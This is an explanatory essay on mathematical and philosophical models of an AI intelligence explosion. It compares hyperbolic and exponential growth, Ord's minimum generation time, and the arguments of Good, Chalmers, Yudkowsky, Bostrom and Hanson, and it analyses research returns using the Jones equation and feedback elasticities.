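Growth after full automation depends on how quickly the technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the general frontier of technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

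Running every possible experiment at once is not a feasible way to escape the problem. Trammell gives the example of a neural network with ten trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a cube so large that light would take more than 10^(1 trillion) years to cross it.

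In a more realistic programme of experiments, the steps of a training run depend on earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide up the promising directions. AI systems can coordinate more easily than humans, since new copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain, up to a limit that further research would have to raise.

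Trammell's limit is weaker than Ord's because it depends on current tools. Better tools raise it, possibly fast enough that the standard result still holds. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, partly because individual AI researchers can also get smarter. He doesn't estimate how fast parallelization technology improves, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. One could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and see at what group size extra agents stop helping.

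### The phases of an explosion

Ord finds it plausible that the generation time falls towards a minimum while each round multiplies A by about the same factor. An explosion would then go through these phases:

0. Human researchers do all the work, and A grows exponentially at their pace.
1. AI does more and more of the research and shortens the rounds. The growth rate climbs from human speed towards machine speed, so growth is super-exponential.
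2. AI does all the research, and the rounds have become about as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
3. A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Suppose each round improves software by 50% and the rounds shorten from a year to a month. In the first phase of the explosion, yearly progress would climb from a factor of 1.5 to 130. After that, the growth rate would stay constant until the upper limit began to slow it.

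The limit in the last phase could be the best possible software for a given amount of hardware, or something much lower. Ord suggests that progress might stall because of missing training data or weaknesses inherited from the system that started the explosion. He warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion ends only when AI is as intelligent as anything can be.

These phases do not follow from his theorem, because they also depend on the assumption that each round multiplies A by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped shortening. If the factor rose each round, as it does in Li and colleagues' model when returns are high, growth would stay super-exponential in the second phase. The minimum generation time keeps A from reaching infinity in all of these cases, but the shape of the curve depends on how research returns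 change as A rises.

### Infinite growth rates and infinite output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) looks for conditions that would produce two types of growth explosion in a whole economy. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit, and in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some date.

For Type I, machines have to do every task in producing goods, while technology keeps improving at a steady rate g. Output is then AK, the level of technology times the stock of machines, and its growth rate is

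g + sA − δ

where s is the share of output invested in new machines and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, the economy invests a fifth of its output, machines wear out at 5% a year and A starts at 0.5. Output then grows by 7% a year. Technology doubles in 35 years, which raises growth to 17%, and 35 years later growth is 37%. The rate goes on rising, but output is finite on every date.

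Type II arises when machines also do all the research and existing ideas make new ones easier to find. More machines produce ideas faster, and better ideas make it possible to build more machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that output can become infinite even when machines do only some of the tasks, as long as machine work can replace human work easily enough. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks limit growth.

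Their paper also lists reasons to doubt these results. AI could search for ideas better than people do, but good ideas might still become scarce. Superintelligent software might not raise output much if production also needs physical tasks that it cannot speed up. They point out that computers became about 10^11 times faster between 1943 and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth. This shows that an enormous gain in one input need not spread to the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do research, since people still did almost all the research in that period.

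In one of their models, innovation stops as the time between inventions approaches zero. Machines take the first step of each invention, and people have to complete it. If the next invention replaces each one immediately, nobody can profit from completing it, so people stop doing the research.

Aghion, Jones and Jones read Kurzweil as expecting a Type I explosion, which fits his double exponential. They think Vinge was predicting Type II, but that is harder to reconcile with his emphasis on a limit to prediction.

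In the equations behind both types, new machines and ideas take effect immediately. If each cycle of the loop took some minimum time, a Type II explosion would become Type I at most. If each cycle also yielded only a constant proportional gain, the growth rate would settle at a higher level. Trammell and Korinek include this outcome in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, their survey of what economic models allow, and compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

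### Infinities that come from the measure

Some measures of AI, however, can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right averages one mistake per 100 tasks. At 99.9% it averages one per 1,000, and at 100% the average gap between mistakes is infinite.

Ordinary progress can therefore look like singular growth. Suppose a system starts at 90% reliability and gains one percentage point every month. The average gap between mistakes begins at 10 tasks and reaches 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. It becomes infinite after ten, when another one-point gain means the system no longer makes mistakes on tasks of that kind. The gap follows an exact hyperbola, with a growth exponent of 2, even though reliability has risen in a straight line.

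Physicists call an infinity of this sort a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. Converting mean time between failures to a percentage removes its infinity, because the percentage stops at 100, but switching to a logarithmic scale would not.

Ord argues that METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. If a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon is about 0.7 times its mean time between failures, so the horizon becomes infinite when the mistakes stop. The benchmark's longest tasks take 16 hours, and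 Ord notes that METR warns against using the current version to estimate longer horizons.

An infinite horizon would be remarkable, but it would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable on tasks of any length of the kinds of computer work in the benchmark. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

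Even computing efficiency has this problem to some extent. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed in areas without such checks. In principle, AI could therefore still be worse than people at some things after a singularity in efficiency.

### How much the missing infinity matters

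In the post for Princeton CITP, Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. That was too strong, because Kremer's model is such a basis. The generation time is a better reason not to expect a literal singularity.

Ord agrees with Sandberg, though, that a model with a singularity can be useful until it breaks down. Because a hyperbola rises so steeply, even a short period of good fit can cover a very large range of A. World population followed von Foerster's curve through roughly a thirtyfold rise. If software followed a hyperbola through a thousandfold rise, its falling below the curve afterwards would matter little to most people.

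Whether this defence works depends on how long the rounds are. Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply a growth exponent of 1.39. With that exponent, and with software initially improving fast enough to double every 4.5 months, A has to rise about 370-fold for progress to become ten times as fast. The table uses Li and colleagues' equation to compare growth without a delay to growth with a fixed delay.

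| Delay before improvements speed up research | A after 12 months (start = 1) | Time for A to reach 370 | Growth rate at that point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 15 months | 10 times |
| One week | 17 | 17 months | 7 times |
| Three months | 4.8 | 30 months | 2.4 times |

Only the top row has a singularity, at 16.7 months. With a one-week delay there is no singularity, but growth over this range is similar. Using the hyperbola to predict when software would be 370 times better would then give an error of about two months. With a three-month delay, the error would be more than a year, and the expected tenfold acceleration would still be far off.

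The three-month figures depend partly on the starting point. In Li and colleagues' equation, the research workforce does not grow until the first improvements come into use. If A had already been growing at the starting rate, and that rate already reflected the delay, A would reach 370 after roughly 22 months, still seven months later than without a delay.

Ord's theorem rules out an infinity whether the delay is one week or three months. Over the range of A that would matter in practice, the length of the delay makes far more difference than the absence of a singularity. A hyperbola is a fair approximation while the doubling time is much longer than the generation time, but it becomes less accurate as the two get close. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and training runs of three months, the two would be close from the start, unless improvements between training runs provide a faster loop.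 Ord suggests that governments could require frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

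## Arguments for an explosion that assume no particular curve

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion don't require it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, without specifying a growth curve. Such arguments still need assumptions about how much each improvement contributes to the next and how long each one takes.

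### Good's argument step by step

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine, one better than people at everything, including designing machines, could design better machines than people can. This follows if being a better designer means producing better designs, not just producing the same designs faster. He then inferred that there would be an intelligence explosion, but this also requires the machine to design machines better than itself, and Good didn't explain why it could.

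The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the missing reason. If people designed the first machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. So if it can design a better machine than people can, it can design one better than itself. If its successor is a better designer still, the same reasoning applies, and the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

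Even if each machine can design a better one, it is still uncertain how much better the next will be and how soon it will be ready. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, the next improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many machines follow. If every machine is instead 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, which is less than a year if a generation lasts a week and about half a century if it lasts a year.

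### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than any human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

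Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious, and thought that years might be reasonable for the later steps. But superintelligence could arrive a few decades after AI+ through steady progress, without a year's worth of research ever being done in a month. His cautious conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, although he uses that term for any rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations.

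For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if unguided evolution could produce human-level intelligence, engineers should be able to as well.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no smarter. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

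### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, the best machine that this first machine can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine people can design. The second machine is then at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intelligent as people, the third at least 1.33 times, and the 49th more than 100 times.

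Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only until systems reach superintelligence. If that takes a hundredfold gain in intelligence, the thesis has to hold for 49 generations with gains of 10% per generation, or 463 with gains of 1%. If every generation takes the same time, this is ordinary exponential growth, so the thesis alone doesn't make the growth rate rise.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and replies that small differences in design ability can have large results. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities were not vastly greater than an average person's, but who helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This compares two people at the same stage of knowledge, so it gives little guide to what happens after many rounds, when designers have used up the easier ideas. The philosopher David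 Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and the AI researcher François Chollet both doubt that the gains would last. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis, which he considered the most promising target.

The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, successive 10% increases become equal additions, so each is a smaller percentage of the total than the one before. Chalmers accepts this and asks only for a measure that fits people's intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent.

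Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises with the first. This version suits current AI well, because programming is easier to test than intelligence. But programming ability could explode while other abilities lag behind, which he calls a correlation obstacle.

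The obstacles he takes most seriously are matters of choice, unrelated to returns. People might decide not to build smarter systems, or forbid others to, and AI systems might decline to create successors. When he raised the possibility of a ban at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff thought the US government would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build smarter systems first.

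### Intelligence and speed

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster but not necessarily better. Either could happen without the other. To support the claim that superintelligence will come soon, he adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

In Chalmers's combined example, each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Each generation therefore takes half as much calendar time as the last, and infinitely many would fit into four years, though he says physical limits would prevent this. The table shows different assumptions about speed, with each generation still 10% more intelligent than the last.

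| Assumption about speed | Time for a hundredfold rise in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Machines never get faster | 98 years |
| Speed doubles every generation | Just under 4 years |
| Speed stops doubling after ten generations | 4 years and 1 month |
| Speed doubles, but no generation takes less than three months | 15 years |

Stopping the doubling after ten generations removes the infinity but delays the result by only a month. Requiring each generation to take at least three months delays it by 11 years. The example also assumes that design work consists entirely of thinking, which speeds up with the machine, and leaves out training runs and chip manufacturing.

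Chalmers adds that a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence soon ran out.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about returns on investment. An AI system can use cognitive work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which increase its capacity for such work. Yudkowsky asked whether these returns, when reinvested, sustain further growth or die out.

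He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron split a uranium atom, the atom released more neutrons, which could split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

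About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the speed of growth depended on how long they took to arrive. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per round is the same in both cases, so a doubling takes about 1,160 rounds, but an average round lasts a tenth of a second with the late neutrons and less than a ten-thousandth of a second with prompt neutrons alone.

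For AI, k would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky distinguishes three outcomes: a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an "explosion" with k far above 1 and quick reinvestment. If the first improvement is worth one unit, ten rounds with a k of 0.5 bring the total to 2, and later rounds add almost nothing. With a k of 1.1 the total is 16, and with 2.3, a value typical of a nuclear explosion, it is nearly 3,200. A k of 1.1 takes 61 rounds to reach that total, which could still be quick if the rounds were short.

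One argument for a fizzle is that many problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that invests an amount of work w would then gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Adding that to the original work and reinvesting the total gives a gain of 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it. A commenter on *New report*, Yudkowsky's summary of the paper, pointed out that nobody had said what units the work was in. This matters because the calculation adds a gain in performance to an amount of work as if they were the same kind of quantity.

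The historical evidence that Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. But better algorithms allowed Deep Rybka 3 to reach a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue used to reach about 2,700. Intel had to invest exponentially more in each generation of chips, but the chips' performance grew faster than the investment. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these cases, because each describes returns on a different kind of investment.

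Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms. This is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as a ceiling, but it doesn't show that k is above 1 for AI research. His fastest scenario also needs improvements that take effect without new chip factories, such as rewritten software or rented servers. He considers Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses people at everything, a much stronger assumption than necessary, since a system might begin improving itself well before then.

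### Bostrom's ratio

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the problem into two parts. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains, the model is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. People supply the effort at first, but the system may later supply most of it, and optimization power would then rise with the system's intelligence.

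Suppose the system supplies all the optimization power, which equals its intelligence I, and both I and recalcitrance start at 1. The growth of I then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change | I after half a year | I after 1 year | I after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as I² | 1/I | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Rises as I | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Stays at 1 | I | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
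| Falls as 1/I | I² | 2 | no finite value | – |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improvement, rises in proportion to intelligence, a fully self-improving system makes only linear progress. If recalcitrance is constant, the system's growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only if optimization power divided by recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence. Bostrom's equation is therefore compatible with every growth curve, and it gives a forecast only when combined with claims about both optimization power and recalcitrance.

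Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days. He suggests that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could be low around human level, partly because of "overhangs", which are resources that a new system could suddenly exploit, such as spare computers or all the text on the internet.

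A reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would probably have used these resources on the way to human-level AI, and that each can help only once. Developers have trained language models on much of the internet from early on, which supports the objection about text. The reader concluded that a fast takeoff must come mainly from a huge rise in optimization power, and that Bostrom had not indicated how large that rise would be.

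### Hanson's growth modes

Yudkowsky attributes the idea of a "combustion" roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who reached a dramatic forecast without assuming that machines improve their own intelligence. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into long periods of exponential growth, separated by jumps to a shorter doubling time. He calls each jump a "singularity".

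Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison favoured the exponentials, because a sum of four has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Hanson preferred a model with three growth modes, which allows some transitions to be more gradual than others.

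| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 times |

An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, even though its growth would be exactly exponential. Hanson found it hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, and he didn't expect an infinite series of faster growth modes.

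The estimate in weeks is uncertain because it extrapolates from only a few past transitions. Hanson's four-exponential model gives anything from 18 days to four years for the next doubling time. When he fitted this model and the three-mode model to data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-mode model predicted only 22-fold. The three-mode model's equations also imply that growth should have passed 5% a year by about 2020, but the world economy still grows by about 3%. In a version from December 2000, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

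In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that machines able to do most human mental work might cause the next jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect almost everything, while improving any single sector would not be enough because each is a small part of the economy. Companies could make these machines far faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of each machine would fall with the price of computing. As the economy grew, it would also spend more on improving computers.

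Hanson stresses that the forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence rises. Machines that matched people and never got smarter could still cause the jump. The article takes an economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds up its growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and gets a new doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months, which would be almost as dramatic.

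### A tenfold speed-up of the same curve

Felten argues in a post for Princeton CITP that exponential growth does not imply an explosion, since a savings account earning 1% grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Whether exponential growth is explosive depends on its rate, and the same is true of other curves. In Ord's example, AI speeds up progress tenfold, changing the human-only curve A(t) to A(10t), so each year brings a decade of progress.

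If progress sped up tenfold, software that had been doubling in quality every nine months would improve 10,000-fold in one year instead of ten. The argument also works if progress is slowing down, because one year would still bring what would otherwise have taken ten. Six months at that pace would bring five years of advances, which would count as an intelligence explosion. Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers.

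Speeding up the whole curve tenfold takes more than making researchers ten times as productive. A decade of progress on the human-only curve comes partly from ten years of growth in computing power and research staff. Fitting that progress into one year would require those inputs to grow ten times as fast, or AI to make up the difference. If a company's researchers became ten times as productive but its supply of chips grew at the usual pace, it would probably make less than a decade of progress each year.

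These arguments therefore require different returns to improvement. Returns here are constant if each round of improvement brings the same percentage gain as the last, and rising if that percentage grows.

| Argument | Returns it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Gains that do not shrink away, which he did not argue for | Short generations |
| Chalmers, intelligence explosion | Constant, for enough generations to reach superintelligence | Fast hardware, if it is to happen soon |
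| Yudkowsky | Constant, with k above 1 | Quick reinvestment |
| Bostrom, fast takeoff | Constant or rising, unless outside effort grows enormously | Optimization power that is high relative to recalcitrance |
| Hanson | No rise in machine intelligence beyond human level | Machines that can replace most human labour |
| Ord, tenfold speed-up | Only a one-time increase in pace | Inputs that keep up with the faster pace |

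Only self-sustaining acceleration requires rising returns. Evidence of diminishing returns would count against it and, if the returns were low enough, would also undermine the arguments of Chalmers and Yudkowsky. Diminishing returns could shorten a one-time speed-up, but they would not rule out one large enough to fit years of progress into months.

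## The returns to research that decide whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows

Whether automated research keeps speeding up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones wrote in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies.

### The Jones equation

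Earlier growth models made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers, much as Kremer's model makes it proportional to the number of people. Twice as many researchers would then double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is

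dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology (software quality, in the case of AI), L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Kremer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

Lambda (λ) measures how much discoveries increase with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. In practice λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With a λ of 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as many discoveries. Beta measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. Economists call this effect "fishing out", because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

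Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

The top of this fraction rises with research effort, and the bottom rises as ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, only the bottom rises, so growth slows. If β is 1, for example, A rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Keeping the growth rate constant while A doubles takes 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers, because the numerator has to rise by the same factor as the denominator. That is twice as many if λ and β are both 1, and 2.7 times as many if λ is 0.7 and β is 1. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate. If r is 0.7 and effort doubles every year, A will eventually double about every 17 months.

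This is why people often describe r as the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that the effort has to be cumulative because technology builds on all the work people have done so far. A company that doubles its research staff does not immediately have technology that is twice as good.

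### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stops growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether software improvements alone could then keep progress accelerating. In reality, the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would make an acceleration easier.

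Ord shows how to put this into the Jones equation. The amount of AI labour is C × A, where C is the computing power that runs AI researchers and A is how efficiently the software uses it. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, and the growth exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β

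Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. This is because when A doubles, the denominator of the growth rate still rises by a factor of 2^β, but the numerator now rises by a factor of 2^λ without anyone hiring more people or buying more chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill illustrate the same condition with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output. If it reinvests a tenth of its output, its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, it needs to add 4 units to keep growing at 1%, so it has to produce 40. Growth speeds up if it produces more than 40 and slows if it produces less.

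The table shows how long ten doublings of A, a 1,024-fold improvement, take when the first one takes a year.

| Researchers | λ | β | r | p | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | any | 1 | – | 0 | 1,023 years | 512 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30 years | 6.5 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
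| AI on fixed chips | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| AI on fixed chips | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 years | 1 month |

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, but growth never stops. The next ten doublings would take about 240 years. Progress would still be far faster than with a fixed human staff, which would need a millennium for the first ten. Feedback from AI into research can therefore matter a great deal even when it is too weak to make progress accelerate.

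The last two rows have the same r but different speeds. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, while how fast the doubling times shrink depends on the difference between them. The equation reaches infinity after about 4.1 years in the last row, three months after the tenth doubling, and after 7.7 years in the row above. Actual progress would fall behind both curves before then because each generation takes a minimum amount of time.

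Duplication of work can only push λ below 1, but a λ of 1.4 makes sense if doubling software quality (A) is worth more than doubling the number of researchers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it probably is, because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. If one doubling of A is worth two doublings of the number of researchers, a λ of 0.7 has the same effect in the loop as a λ of 1.4.

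### Fast progress and accelerating progress

All the rows in the table start with a one-year doubling, but the starting speed depends on how many chips the AI researchers have. With a λ of 0.7, ten times as much computing power makes progress five times as fast at every level of A. Ten doublings with an r of 0.7 then take six years instead of 30, but each doubling still takes 23% longer than the last, because adding chips changes the constant k but not p.

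Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches this conclusion with a different model. Burtsev defines a reproduction number as the boost an improvement gives to later research divided by the difficulty it adds. As with Yudkowsky's k, gains grow from round to round only if this number is above 1. If research follows the Jones equation, the boost is λ and the added difficulty is β, so the reproduction number equals r.

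Burtsev also accounts for improvements that are delayed or lost. An AI system might propose a better training method that then waits for human review, fails an evaluation or never reaches the next model. If only half of the potential boost survives, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. A company could raise the surviving share by testing and reviewing faster, without making its models any smarter.

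A loop's r can pass the threshold of 1 before its progress looks unusual, because the acceleration is slow at first. Progress can also be very fast when r is 1 or less, if a company has enough chips and staff. A steep benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence about r. Burtsev recommends measuring the boost and the added difficulty over several development cycles.

### Two routes to exponential growth

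In a closed loop on fixed chips, exponential growth requires an r of exactly 1, the same knife-edge condition as before. But the exactness matters only if growth continues indefinitely. A loop with an r close to 1 would look exponential for as long as most people would care to forecast. If β is 1 and λ is 0.99, ten doublings take 10.3 years, instead of the 10 they take when λ is exactly 1. If λ is 1.01, they take 9.7 years, and the model doesn't reach infinity for 145 years.

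The other route to exponential growth is to keep adding inputs. If humans do the research and their number grows exponentially, technology also grows exponentially for any r above zero. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) gives the long-run growth rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Neither factor has to take a special value for growth to be exponential.

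AI has progressed this way so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. When inputs grow this fast, steady exponential progress is not evidence that r is 1.

The two routes can also combine. Suppose AI does all the research, r is below 1 and the computing power for AI researchers grows exponentially. Research effort then grows at the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software. Software eventually grows at r times the growth rate of effort, so its growth rate settles at r/(1−r) times that of computing power.

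| r | Growth of software, relative to growth of computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 times |
| 0.7 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 9 times |
| 1 or more | No steady rate: growth keeps accelerating |

If AI does all the research, r is 0.7 and computing power doubles every year, software eventually doubles about every five months. If humans did the research and their number doubled every year, software would double every 17 months. Fully automating research could therefore more than triple the pace of software progress while keeping it exponential, although progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

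This kind of growth lasts only as long as the inputs keep growing. According to Jones (2022), US economic growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people became better educated, the economy allocated resources better and a growing share of the world's effort went into research. None of these trends can continue forever. An AI company also cannot keep tripling its staff and chips every year, and when it stops, the pace of progress will depend on what the closed loop can sustain.

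### Multiplying and adding elasticities

The Jones equation treats λ and β as constants and research effort as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They draw a diagram in which arrows connect the quantities that affect one another, and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs.

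The baseline model has two loops. In one, the level of algorithms directly affects how easy they are to improve further. In the other, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research.

Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up research by 0.9%. The strength of the core loop is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the direct loop adds 0.1, the total is 0.82 and progress slows. If AI that is 1% more capable sped up research by 1.2% instead, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. In the Jones equation with AI researchers, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the core loop has a strength of λ, so the total is p.

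For most technologies, nearly all the feedback comes through the direct loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop's strength is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI would have to come from the core loop.

The method avoids the problem that nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. If capability is measured on a scale where it rises twice as fast in percentage terms, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms doubles, and the elasticity of research speed with respect to capability halves. Their product stays the same, so this condition does not depend on the scale, unlike Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

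Full automation doesn't guarantee that the condition is met, because even if AI did every research task, diminishing returns could be steep enough to keep the total below 1. Full automation isn't required either, because the total can exceed 1 with people still in the loop if better AI raises their output enough.

Elasticities can also change as progress continues. Suppose training an AI system has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1% saving on that step cuts the total computing power needed by 0.5%. Once AI has reduced the step's computing needs to a tenth of their original level, a 1% saving on it cuts the total by only 0.09%. Even if the step needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient as at the start. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. Shortages of data, experimental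 compute or human judgement could weaken the core loop in the same way.

### Feedback through chips and investment

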